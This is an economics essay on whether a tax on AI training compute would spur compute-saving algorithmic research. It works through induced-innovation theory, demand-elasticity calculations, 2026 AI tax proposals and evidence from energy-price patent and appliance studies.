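# Whether a Compute Tax Would Accelerate Compute-Efficient Algorithmic Research

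## The training-compute tax and the argument that efficiency research would defeat it

A training-compute tax charges developers for the computation they use to train AI models, either per unit or per dollar spent. Some people who worry about catastrophic harm from AI favor such a tax because it would slow the development of the most powerful systems. A common reply is that developers would learn to train equally capable models with less computation, so the tax would apply to less and less computation while the danger stayed the same or grew. Nobody has observed such a tax in practice, so the evidence on this reply comes from related cases, such as energy prices and chip shortages, and from what researchers know about how efficiency improves.

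### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, as the model processes data. For ordinary language models, this takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute, C, was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. Developers also use research compute for experiments that develop and test methods before the final run. A tax could cover research compute or exempt it.

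Two runs of the same size can produce very different models, because one developer has a better architecture, better data or a better training procedure. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is how much capability a method gets from each FLOP relative to some reference method. Its growth over time is algorithmic progress, which researchers often state as the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

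E = A × C

A developer that uses the reference method (A = 1) for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP. If someone finds a method that reaches the same capability with half the FLOPs, A rises to 2. The developer can then keep the run at 10²⁶ FLOP and get an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or train a model as capable as before with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The efficiency argument is about the gap between C, which a per-FLOP tax falls on, and E, which the danger rises with so far as it follows from capability.

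### Why anyone would tax training

A factory that pollutes a river harms people downstream and, without a tax, can ignore that harm in its decisions. A Pigouvian, or corrective, tax charges the factory an amount equal to the damage so that it takes the harm into account. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) extend the idea to catastrophic risk, meaning loss of control over AI systems or severe misuse such as the development of bioweapons. They argue that developers keep the gains from frontier models while society at large bears the possible harms, which do not enter decisions about scaling and release. They concede that any estimate of what those harms would cost is speculative, which makes the tax rate hard to set. When a harm arises in production and is hard to reverse, they would tax it close to its source, which favors taxing the training of a dangerous model over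 taxing its use.

Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view by different reasoning in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*. The post is undated, but its references to GPT-4 and AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, suggest that he wrote it in spring 2023. He was responding to Brian Slesinsky, who had suggested a small tax on each call to a language model. Mowshowitz objected that this would push developers to train the most powerful model possible, so that each call would be worth the tax. He preferred to tax training runs, "ideally in super-linear fashion" as model size, compute and data increase, so that a run twice as large would be taxed more than twice as much. Small models for everyday work would be taxed lightly.

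He also thought training would be easier to police than use, because if a model turns up in service, the authorities can at least ask whether anyone paid the tax on it. He expected people who tried to avoid the tax to do so "in ways that we are likely to prefer." That last claim is in dispute here, because finding a method that needs fewer FLOPs is a lawful way to pay less, and it is far from obvious that anyone worried about catastrophe should prefer it.

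Sammet and Wale's *Data taxation*, written for a hackathon on AI governance, proposes a similar tax on the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes of training data, above an exempt amount. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so this comes close to a tax on FLOPs. In their example, the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text is $1 billion, about 200 times their estimate of its training cost. At the same rate, the tax on a skin-cancer classifier with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images is 73 cents.

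Compute is a practical tax base because an inspector can count it. Other proposed bases are harder to define. One skeptic in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, from May 2026, asked what counts as one robot and how anyone would identify one token. A FLOP is a definite operation on a physical chip. But the same chips train models, run experiments and serve customers, so a tax on training needs a record of how the chips were used. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors verify the figures. In their illustration, a company spends 64% of its compute on research and development of capabilities and 19% on serving customers. They have in mind a quantity limit, a 15% cap, rather than a tax, but a tax collector would need much the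 same records.

The other attraction, that compute has tracked capability, is less reliable. With a fixed method, more training compute lowers a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text outside its training data. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports internal measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic in which lower loss accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But it also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss despite capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward. A tax that counted only pretraining compute would miss this stage.

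A reader of Sammet and Wale objected that the risk from training runs, unlike the damage from carbon, isn't proportional to the amount taxed. A carbon tax can charge by the ton because a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the damage of one. But the first company to train a new generation of model adds a significant risk, while a later company that just matches it adds somewhat less, and a tax based only on the size of the run would charge both the same. The reader would prefer to have an international body license the largest runs. This is a serious objection to any claim that a FLOP tax prices the harm accurately. It doesn't settle whether the tax would reduce the harm, and supporters need only that weaker claim.

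### The compute taxes of the 2026 debate

Most people who argued about a "compute tax" in 2026 were arguing about money and jobs. If AI replaces workers, governments lose the income and payroll taxes those workers paid, and computing power looks like something they could tax instead. Whether it is a good tax base has little to do with catastrophic risk, but the two debates are easy to confuse because they share a name.

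Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, give the economists' main objection to taxing compute to raise revenue. Computing hardware is capital that firms use to produce other things, so taxing it discourages investment and reduces what the economy can produce. A government can raise revenue with less loss of output by taxing final consumption. The reasoning goes back to a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that a well-designed tax system leaves production undistorted. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore reserve compute taxes mainly for a distant stage in which autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for their own purposes, and even then they would exempt AI development.

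None of this refutes the case for a corrective tax. Korinek and Lockwood explicitly set existential risk aside, and they consider taxing harmful side effects sound public finance. If training a certain kind of model endangers other people, the purpose of the tax is to discourage that investment. But they do show that the tax reduces output, so it should provide some safety in return.

The same goes for two blunter critics. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, complains that the tax discourages the investments that make AI cheaper and more widely available, and a safety advocate could fully agree. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that taxing AI's inputs rewards firms "for minimizing taxable inputs rather than for producing efficiently." Cato is objecting to waste in a debate about revenue, but its claim is also the first step of the efficiency argument.

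Opposition from industry-minded think tanks followed similar lines. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, written in June for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, gave four reasons against the tax:

- It would slow productivity growth, which the Congressional Budget Office already expects to run at only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035.
- It would send investment abroad, to places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates.
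- It would do little to protect the tax base, because by ITIF's reckoning labor's share of income would have to fall five percentage points in a single year before revenue declined.
- It would address a wave of mass unemployment that Ostertag thinks extremely unlikely.

Only the point about investment abroad matters much for a tax on dangerous training, because a run that moves to an untaxed country is as risky as before. But relocation could weaken the tax even if efficiency didn't, and vice versa.

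The remark closest to the present question came from Gordon and Patel in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, published by the Tax Policy Center on August 7, 2026. They observed that a tax on training compute discourages the training that makes models better and that "its base shrinks as that training grows more efficient." The base is the quantity taxed, here FLOPs. They made the point in passing and did not estimate how fast the base would shrink or say whether the tax itself would hasten the shrinkage. Their larger theme was that the goals of slowing AI and raising revenue conflict. For a corrective tax, lost revenue is a success if developers train less, but not necessarily if they train the same models on fewer FLOPs.

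By early December 2026, legislators had proposed several taxes on AI, but no bill or official proposal for a tax on training compute had come to light. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy, 2026) surveyed the proposals in August. Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax the gross receipts of data center operators. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity at data centers with more than a megawatt of capacity. Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would tax tokens to pay for public jobs. A company would pay on the value of the tokens it sells or on its AI revenue, whichever is higher, and the rate would rise with unemployment (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In October, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) listed taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and automation, but none of the 34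 was a charge on training compute as such. Later that month, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that Wyden was still pursuing a data center excise.

An electricity charge indirectly raises the cost of training, but the Salinas rate is too low to test the argument. If a rented AI chip draws about a kilowatt and costs, say, two dollars an hour, the charge would add one cent per hour, or half a percent.

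### Four claims in a chain

Anthropic has made a version of the efficiency argument. According to Lorica, it warned that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could find better ways to train in the meantime. Anthropic was discussing a limit, not a tax, and such a limit would constrain Anthropic itself. Faivre and Cen, writing more neutrally about a tax on the electricity AI uses, say a developer might respond by switching to more compute-efficient algorithms. They count the switch as progress only if it reduces net harm rather than moving the harm outside the tax base.

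Spelled out for a tax on training compute, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. The tax raises the reward for methods that save compute.
2. Researchers respond, and find more such methods than they would have found anyway.
3. Algorithmic efficiency rises by enough to matter.
4. The tax then loses its base, and the risk grows.

Each claim can fail separately, and a failure at any point breaks the argument.

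The most believable part of the argument is that a tax would increase the reward for efficiency research. Suppose compute costs $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, so that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million. A method that halves the compute needed for the same model saves $50 million. A tax of 50 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP raises the cost of the run to $150 million, so the same method now saves $75 million. Economists call innovation prompted by such a price increase induced innovation, an idea that goes back to John Hicks in 1932. But the reward grows this much only if the developer still wants a run of that size. If the tax leads it to cut the run by a third, its bill returns to $100 million and the method again saves $50 million.

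How much an efficiency gain lowers the tax also depends on how the tax scales with compute. If the tax grows with the square of compute, as it might under one version of Mowshowitz's proposal, halving the compute cuts the tax to a quarter. Sammet and Wale preferred a linear tax partly for this reason. In their example, an unexpected advance halves the number of parameters a dangerous system needs. A linear tax of $1 trillion would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, while a steeply curved one might shrink by a factor of a million.

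A bigger reward does not produce research by itself, however. Good researchers are scarce, and developers already had ample reason to economize because compute was expensive even before any tax. Testing new methods also takes compute, so a tax that covers research as well as final training runs would raise the cost of the efficiency research it is supposed to stimulate, and could even slow it down.

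Algorithmic efficiency improves every year without a tax, so only the extra improvement caused by the tax would offset its effect. Suppose the tax leaves training compute 30% below where it would otherwise have been. Efficiency would have to be 43% higher than it would have been without the tax to return effective compute to its untaxed level, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.43. If efficiency is only 10% higher, effective compute is 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77 of its untaxed level, so the tax still reduces effective compute by 23%.

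For a single developer, an efficiency gain can affect the tax base and the risk separately, although people tend to mention them together. A developer that doubles its efficiency and trains the same model as before uses half the FLOPs and pays half the tax, and its model is no more capable. If it uses as many FLOPs as before, which economists would call a rebound, it pays the same tax and its model becomes more capable. The shrinking base that concerns Gordon and Patel reduces revenue but may not affect safety. Both problems arise when the method spreads. A system that used to take 10²⁶ FLOP now takes half that, so some developers who could not have paid for the larger run can pay for the smaller one, tax included. How much danger they add depends on how fast new methods leave the laboratories that find them, and on how capable the leading models already are by the time the newcomers catch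 up.

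## When a higher compute price rewards saving compute

A compute tax increases the reward for efficiency research only if developers don't cut their compute use too much in response. In the example of the $100 million run, cutting the run by a third was enough to cancel the increase. Economists have debated the general version of this problem since the 1930s, mostly about labor rather than compute.

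### From Hicks to Acemoglu

Hicks stated the idea of induced innovation in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of his 1932 book *The Theory of Wages*. He wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention," and that the inventions use less of whatever has become relatively expensive. He wanted to explain why most inventions seemed to save labor, while wireless was the only clear case he could offer of a capital-saving invention. He attributed this to capital growing faster than the workforce, which made labor relatively expensive.

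He thought firms could respond in ways other than invention. They can shift toward products that need less of the expensive input, or take up known methods that were not profitable before. An AI developer facing a tax could train a small specialized model instead of a large general one, or adopt a published technique it had never used. Both responses reduce the FLOPs it uses without requiring new research.

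It isn't obvious from Hicks's sentence why expensive labor should steer a firm toward saving labor in particular, since the firm gains as much from a dollar saved on machines as from a dollar saved on wages. The best answer is that a 1% saving is worth more on a larger bill. The incentive then depends on the size of the bill, not the price alone, and a higher price can shrink the bill if the firm buys much less.

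The theory that grew out of Hicks's remark in the 1960s had a different weakness. It assumed that firms chose from a set of possible inventions, some saving mostly labor and others mostly capital, and that prices determined the choice. In *Some Skeptical Thoughts on the Theory of Induced Innovation* (1973), William Nordhaus objected that the theory took this set and the knowledge behind it as given, so it could not really explain the path of technology. The same objection applies to compute. A tax can make a training method that uses less compute more valuable without making one any easier to find. Nordhaus was still cautious decades later, when he wrote in the National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011) that it was "a major open question" whether induced innovation has a large or small effect on climate policy.

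Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, rebuilt the theory with tools from the study of long-run growth. His *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (2001) confirmed many of the earlier insights but added what he called the market-size effect. *Directed Technical Change* (2002) weighed it against the price effect. The price effect draws inventors toward scarce inputs, because whatever those inputs produce is expensive. The market-size effect draws them toward abundant inputs, because an invention earns more when there is more of the input to use it with. Both effects apply to a compute tax, which raises the value of each FLOP saved but reduces the number of FLOPs there are to save.

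Those two papers are about the direction of invention. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, asked whether scarcity increases total technological advance. He knew of historical cases suggesting that it does. Robert Allen, an economic historian, had argued that high wages led inventors to develop the spinning jenny in Britain, and that low wages slowed its adoption in France and India. But high wages also reduce the number of workers who could use a new machine and the profits that could pay for it.

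Acemoglu proved that labor scarcity encourages technological advances if better technology lowers the marginal product of labor (the extra output from one more worker), and discourages them if better technology raises it. In most standard models of economic growth, technology raises the marginal product of labor, so scarce labor slows progress.

This test is stricter than the one Hicks used. He called an invention labor-saving if it raised the marginal product of capital by more than that of labor, even if it raised both. An invention can therefore be labor-saving in his sense and still become less attractive when labor is scarce.

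Acemoglu treated a carbon tax as a separate case from a high wage, though a carbon tax looks more like a compute tax than a high wage does. In his model, pollution is a by-product, and green technology by definition reduces it, so a higher tax always increases the return to green technology. Compute, however, is an input that developers choose to buy, and a developer with a better method might buy more of it.

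### What a 1% efficiency gain is worth

None of these economists was writing about compute, so applying their reasoning to it requires a new calculation based on assumptions rather than data.

Let V(E) be the dollar value to a developer of having effective compute E, where E = A × C. Let p be the price of a FLOP before tax and t the tax rate, so that the developer pays q = p(1 + t). It chooses C to maximize

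V(A × C) − qC

The developer keeps adding compute until the last FLOP is worth its price, q. At that point A × V′(E) = q, where V′(E) is the value of one more unit of effective compute. If A rises by 1% and C stays the same, E also rises by 1%, which is worth 0.01 × E × V′(E). Since V′(E) = q/A and E = A × C, this equals 0.01 × qC, or 1% of the developer's compute bill, tax included. The developer could also adjust C, but C was already at its best level, so a small adjustment would add almost nothing.

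The next step is to see what the tax does to the bill. A unit of effective compute costs q/A. The demand elasticity ε is the percentage by which the developer cuts E when that price rises by 1%. If ε is constant and A has not yet changed, then

qC is proportional to q^(1 − ε)

The 1 in the exponent is the price effect and the −ε is the market-size effect. The bill, and with it the reward for efficiency, rises with the tax only if ε is below 1. For a 50% tax, which multiplies q by 1.5, the results are:

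| Demand elasticity ε | Change in compute bought | Change in reward for a 1% efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +50% |
| 0.5 | −18% | +22% |
| 1 | −33% | none |
| 1.5 | −46% | −18% |

A developer that spent $100 million before the tax would spend about $122 million if ε is 0.5 and $82 million if it is 1.5. The percentages in the last column also hold for large efficiency gains, as long as ε stays constant.

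The figures in the table apply if the pre-tax price, p, doesn't change. But AI developers buy a large share of the world's advanced chips, so chip prices could fall if they all bought fewer. If p fell by 10%, the 50% tax would raise q by only 35%, and at ε = 0.5 the reward would rise by 16% instead of 22%.

The same condition can be stated without elasticities. The tax leaves the developer with less effective compute, so it raises the reward for saving compute only if each doubling of effective compute is worth fewer dollars than the one before. Suppose the step from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵ is worth $1 billion. A tax that moves the developer from the higher level back to the lower one makes efficiency more valuable if the next doubling would have been worth $800 million, and less valuable if it would have been worth $1.2 billion.

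This is also Acemoglu's condition, with compute in place of labor. When ε is below 1, a better method makes the last FLOP worth less, so the developer buys fewer FLOPs. In general, a tax raises the reward for exactly those methods that would lead a developer to buy less compute.

Many people expect more efficient AI to increase the total use of compute, an outcome known as the Jevons paradox. For training compute, this requires an ε above 1. Under the rule above, a tax makes efficiency research less rewarding in that case, so someone who expects the paradox to hold for training can't also argue that a tax would make this research more rewarding.

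They could still argue that a compute tax would reward methods that replace compute with something else, as when a developer pays experts to write worked examples that a model would otherwise have to discover through trial and error. The parallel with labor is a machine that takes over a worker's task, and Acemoglu showed that such machines tend to pass his test. In his numerical example, a minimum wage 25% above the market wage cuts employment almost in half and the total wage bill by 36%, yet it raises the equilibrium level of labor-replacing technology from 0.75 to 0.80 on the model's scale. A compute tax could similarly encourage research on replacing compute while discouraging research on getting more from each FLOP.

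### The amount of efficiency research and its share

A tax could also reduce the amount of efficiency research while making it a larger share of AI researchers' work, because the amount depends on ε and the share depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between effective compute and other inputs such as data and staff.

Hicks introduced σ in the same 1932 chapter. It is zero if a product needs a fixed quantity of an input, and infinite if other inputs can replace that input perfectly. He showed that when an input becomes more plentiful, its share of total income rises only if σ is above 1. A tax makes compute scarcer, so compute's share of a developer's costs rises if σ is below 1. If salaries and data prices stay the same, the ratio of compute spending to all other spending is proportional to q^(1 − σ).

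Suppose ε is 1.5 and σ is 0.3. A 50% tax then reduces the compute bill by 18% and the bill for the other input by about 39%, so the ratio of the compute bill to the other bill rises by 33%. If research on each input changes in proportion to its reward, and the two kinds of research were equal before the tax, efficiency research grows from 50% of the total to 57% even though the amount of it falls by 18%. An observer who counted the share of papers on efficient training would wrongly conclude that the tax had accelerated efficiency research.

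A low σ helps keep ε low but doesn't guarantee it. If a developer can hire staff and buy data at fixed prices, and doubling all its inputs doubles its output, ε is a weighted average of σ and the elasticity of customers' demand for the finished product. The weight on the customer elasticity is compute's share of costs, so customer demand matters more as that share grows. With a compute share of 60%, a σ of 0.3 and a customer elasticity of 1.5, ε is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.02. With ε this close to 1, the tax has practically no effect on the reward for saving compute.

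In the short run, staff and data may be fixed. Acemoglu worked out the condition for this case with labor. Applied to compute, with constant returns and a fixed product price, the condition is that the tax raises the reward for saving compute if compute's share of costs is below 1 − σ. When σ is 0.3, the limit is 70%, so a developer with a 60% share meets the condition. A tax could therefore give the same developer more reason to save compute in the first year but no extra reason a few years later.

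Evidence on σ is thin, and the best-known estimates measure something slightly different. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can substitute between research compute and researchers' labor. The two are strong substitutes in their baseline model, but σ is near zero when they account for the growing size of frontier experiments. They had trouble measuring both research compute and wages, and the two models give such different estimates that the data hardly settle even whether σ is above or below 1. Substitution within research may also differ from substitution in building the final model.

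Theorists have mostly made assumptions about σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets it between 0 and 1 for the tasks that make up AI research, and leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats labor, data and several uses of compute as separate possible bottlenecks, any of which could hold progress back when the others are plentiful. The possibility of such bottlenecks is a good reason to expect σ to be below 1 in the short run, but a weaker one over several years, when a developer can collect better data or reorganize its staff around smaller runs.

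### Which elasticity fits an AI developer

People who expect a tax to spur efficiency research are often thinking of developers in a race. A developer that must match a rival's capability can't reduce its effective compute, so its ε is near zero and the reward rises by nearly the full 50%.

This is right if the target stays fixed, for example because the rival trains in a country without the tax, but it can fail if both companies pay the tax. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $400 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effective compute. Each does best to spend $100 million. If a tax raises the price of compute by half for both, each still does best to spend $100 million and buys a third less compute. A race of this kind has an ε of 1, and the tax doesn't change the reward for efficiency. The tax's effect on that reward therefore depends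 on whether the companies need a certain level of capability or only need to be ahead.

A developer with a fixed compute budget also has an ε of 1, since it spends the same amount at any price. For this developer, a 1% efficiency gain is worth as much as a 1% larger budget, with or without the tax. It may value that extra 1% more when the tax leaves it with less compute, but only if each doubling of compute is worth less to it than the last.

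Some developers spend more on compute as their revenue grows. When effective compute gets cheaper, such a developer trains a better model, sells more and uses the revenue to buy more compute. A tax reverses this loop and can easily push ε above 1. It also takes money that could have paid for research.

### Evidence from the market for AI models

Most of the available estimates concern the use of finished models, not training. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from hundreds of models. Several providers often host the same open-source model at different prices, which allows price comparisons for the same model. A simple regression across models gave a price elasticity of 0.55, but this understates the response to price because better models both cost more and attract more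 use. Controlling for the model raised the estimate to 1.08, and the paper's preferred version, which compares providers of one model on the same day, gave 1.11.

Both figures are slightly above 1, but they overstate the whole market's response. A customer who leaves one provider for a cheaper one counts as lost demand for the first, even if total use hasn't changed. OpenRouter also automatically sends some requests to cheaper providers. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller, which would put it below 1 in the short run.

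OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI* (2026), also describes overall demand as inelastic. Businesses with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists move to cheaper models. The study found an exception among some cheap, fast models, whose total use rose sharply as people found more to do with them. BestHub's summary of the findings, *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, says a 10% price cut brings only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. This figure is hard to believe as a measure of how customers react to a price change. If it comes from comparing cheap models with expensive ones, it has the same flaw as the simple regression that gave 0.55.

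A natural experiment in the summer of 2026 seemed to point the other way. OpenAI cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, which OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* attributed to efficiency gains. With a further temporary 50% discount on OpenRouter, Luna was 90% cheaper than before and Terra 60% cheaper for most of the promotion. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. Taken at face value, those numbers imply elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

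These figures mix the effect of price with the arrival of new customers. The two models had launched on July 9, less than three weeks before the discount, and their use might have grown quickly anyway. About three quarters of their gain in market share came from other companies' models. The end of the promotion doubled the price if OpenAI left its list prices unchanged, yet average use over the next six days was 1.38 times as high as during the discount. A higher price normally reduces use, so new customers were evidently still arriving.

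Whether the product-level or market-level elasticity better fits a compute tax depends on who pays the tax. A tax on every developer raises all their costs together, so customers have no untaxed developer to switch to, and the smaller market-level elasticity is the better guide. If only one country imposes the tax, customers can switch to untaxed rivals. The developers who pay it then face a response closer to the product-level elasticity, and have less reason to invest in efficiency.

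Customers buy tokens to get work done, while developers buy training compute to make a better model, often long before they know what it will earn, so even a perfect estimate of token demand would not give ε for training. That ε depends on how much customers will pay for quality. Demirer and colleagues found that one more point on an index of model intelligence is associated with a price about 3.9% higher. A constant percentage means that each further point adds more dollars than the last. If every doubling of effective compute adds about the same number of points, later doublings raise the price by more dollars than earlier ones, which would suggest an ε above 1 for developers of the most capable models.

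I would not lean on that inference.

The index alone explains only about a tenth of the variation in prices, and prices also reflect what a model costs to run. Most customers use models well below the frontier. The finding does show that elasticity can be low for tokens and high for training.

How long developers have to adjust probably matters more than any of these estimates. A developer that has already signed contracts for chips and electricity can't cut its run by much when a tax arrives, so its ε is low at first and its bill jumps. But a new method saves money only once it is ready to use, perhaps a year or two later, and by then the developer will have had time to plan smaller runs. A research manager who looks only at the first bill after the tax will therefore overestimate the value of efficiency. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues doubt that the Jevons paradox holds for tokens in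 the short run but leave it open over longer periods, because firms take time to decide how much to use AI.

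## What energy prices did to energy-saving invention

Economists have not measured how AI researchers respond to the price of compute, but they have studied for decades how inventors respond to the price of energy. Oil prices rose sharply in 1973 and again at the end of the decade, for reasons that had little to do with energy technology, and dated patent records show what inventors did next. Those records can give a rough value for the research response, η, which is the percentage rise in efficiency research when the price of the input rises by 1%.

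### Patents after the oil shocks

The best-known estimate comes from Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), which used US patents from 1970 to 1994. A 1999 working paper of the same title describes how he built the data. He sorted the patents into 22 groups, half for ways of supplying energy, such as solar power, and half for ways of using less, such as recovering waste heat from factories. He left out patents from foreign inventors and government agencies, and dated each patent by its application because inventors usually apply early in a project.

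*Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) reports 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. But total patenting also changes for reasons unrelated to energy. Successful applications by Americans fell from about 55,000 in 1971 to under 32,000 in 1985, then rose to 59,000 by 1990. Popp therefore measured energy patents as a share of all patents. A share can rise while the amount of research falls, as in the earlier example with an ε of 1.5 and a σ of 0.3, but the solar counts show that the amount rose too in at least one field.

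The published article covers 11 technologies and gives a long-run elasticity of 0.354, so a permanent 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises the energy share of patents by about 3.5%. Popp assumed that inventors forecast prices from past prices, and he estimated that each year counts 0.829 times as much as the year after it. The response in the first year is then only

0.354 × (1 − 0.829) ≈ 0.06

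Half of the full response arrives within 3.7 years, 61% within five and 85% within ten. (Popp gives 3.71 years as the mean lag and 4.86 as the median, but his coefficient implies that he swapped them.)

The 1999 version reports a faster and larger response, with an elasticity of 0.125 for the current year's energy price and 0.462 for the previous year's, or 0.587 in total. It pooled more technologies and looked back only one year. Both versions come from the same economist and largely the same patents, so the gap between them is a reason not to treat either estimate as precise.

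### Why the burst didn't last

Patenting in most of the fields Popp studied peaked in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked in 1981. Popp argues that patenting fell because inventors had already found the easier improvements. Politics is an unlikely explanation, because federal support for energy research was at its highest when the decline began.

Popp tested this with citations. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so a patent that later inventors often cite probably gave them something useful. For each year's patents, he estimated how likely later inventors in the same field were to cite them, adjusting for changes in citation habits and for the number of later patents that could have cited them. In most of the 12 fields with enough data, that likelihood fell over time, which suggests that newer patents gave later inventors less to build on.

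This decline affected patenting more than energy prices did. In the 1999 version, an average year's change in the quality of existing knowledge moved patenting by 6.8%, compared with 3.4% for an average year's change in energy prices. Nordhaus had criticized the theory of induced innovation for taking the available knowledge as given, and Popp's results suggest that his criticism was justified.

The price effect is also harder to trust because it depends on how Popp accounted for declining returns to research. When he replaced the citation measure with a simple time trend, the estimated effect of energy prices turned negative. He explains, sensibly, that returns fall fastest when many people are doing research, which is also when prices are high, so ignoring the decline hides the effect of prices. But the estimate of 0.354 is then only as good as citations are at measuring how much is left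 to discover. *Do Energy Prices Induce Progress in Energy-Related Technology?* (Schmitz, 2001) also looked at energy's share of patents, across several countries, and found no significant positive effect of prices. The share rose a little after the second oil shock, dipped, and then rose much more in the years up to 1997.

Some of the first wave in the United States probably came from existing ideas rather than new research. Patents for new ways of supplying energy rose strongly with the current year's price, with an elasticity of 1.08, while the previous year's price had a negative effect. Popp thinks inventors took existing ideas "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. AI developers also have many published techniques that nobody has used in a large run. If a tax led them to try these techniques, efficiency would jump in the first year or so, and anyone who extended that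 trend would greatly overestimate the gains in later years.

### How much energy the inventions saved

A patented invention saves energy only when somebody uses it. In *The effect of new technology on energy consumption* (2001), Popp matched energy patents to 13 industries that might use them, and estimated how each industry's energy use changed as its stock of patented knowledge grew. When energy prices changed, about two thirds of the resulting change in energy use came from substitution, such as using more labor or materials in place of energy, and the other third came from inventions induced by the price change. The median patent saved $14.5 million of energy in the long run, and these industries spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent.

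The one-third share is a short-run figure. In a 1998 version of the same study, Popp simulated a 10% energy tax and found that substitution saved more energy at first, but induced inventions saved much more in the long run because knowledge accumulates.

American industry's record after the oil shocks fits this pattern. Before 1973 the economy used about 20,000 British thermal units of energy per dollar of output. That figure fell from 1974 to 1986, then stayed between 13,000 and 14,000 even though energy had become cheap again. Energy use stayed low partly because machinery takes time to replace, but firms would have had little reason to keep installing efficient machines after prices fell unless those machines were better. The same could happen with compute. If a government taxed training for five years and then repealed the tax, compute would be cheap again, but developers would keep whatever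 methods they had found in the meantime.

### Air conditioners and water heaters

Product catalogs, unlike patents, show what reached the market. For *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999), Newell, Jaffe and Stavins used Sears catalogs from 1958 to 1993 to record the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters.

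Their method separates three things that can make the average product more energy-efficient. A general advance makes it possible to build a model that is both cheaper and more efficient. A change in direction makes efficiency cheaper relative to other features. Manufacturers can also offer more of the efficient models they already know how to build. In AI, a general advance would be a better method overall, a change in direction would be a method that saves FLOPs but is worse in some other way, and the third would be training smaller models with familiar techniques.

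Energy prices had no significant effect on the general rate of advance for any of the three products, but they did affect the direction of innovation in air conditioners. In 1975, cutting a room air conditioner's energy use by 10% added about 4% to its cost. A 10% rise in electricity prices reduced that added cost to roughly 3.6%. The evidence for central air conditioners was similar but weaker. For water heaters, where a 10% saving added about 40% to the cost, prices had no measurable effect on the direction of innovation.

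Newell and colleagues then asked how much efficiency would have improved if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level and the government had set no efficiency standards.

| Product | Efficiency gain, 1973–1993 | Share due to energy prices | Share due to standards | Share due to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 30% | 28% | 24% | 43% |
| Central air conditioners (to 1988) | 59% | 27% | not estimated | 62% |
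| Gas water heaters | 11% | 46% | 68% | −10% |

The shares don't add up to 100% because the effects interact. The negative figure means water heaters would have become slightly less efficient without higher prices and standards. The price shares are uncertain, especially for room air conditioners, where the estimated contribution was 8.2 percentage points with a standard error of 5.0.

Over the period, the price of electricity rose 24% relative to the cost of making air conditioners, and the price of natural gas rose 69% relative to the cost of making water heaters. Dividing the price-induced efficiency gains by these increases gives a gain of about 3.4% for each 10% rise in the relative price of electricity for room air conditioners, but only 0.7% for each 10% rise in the relative price of gas for water heaters. An elasticity from one technology can therefore be badly wrong for another.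 Both estimates also include changes in which already known models were on sale, so the part due to new technology is smaller.

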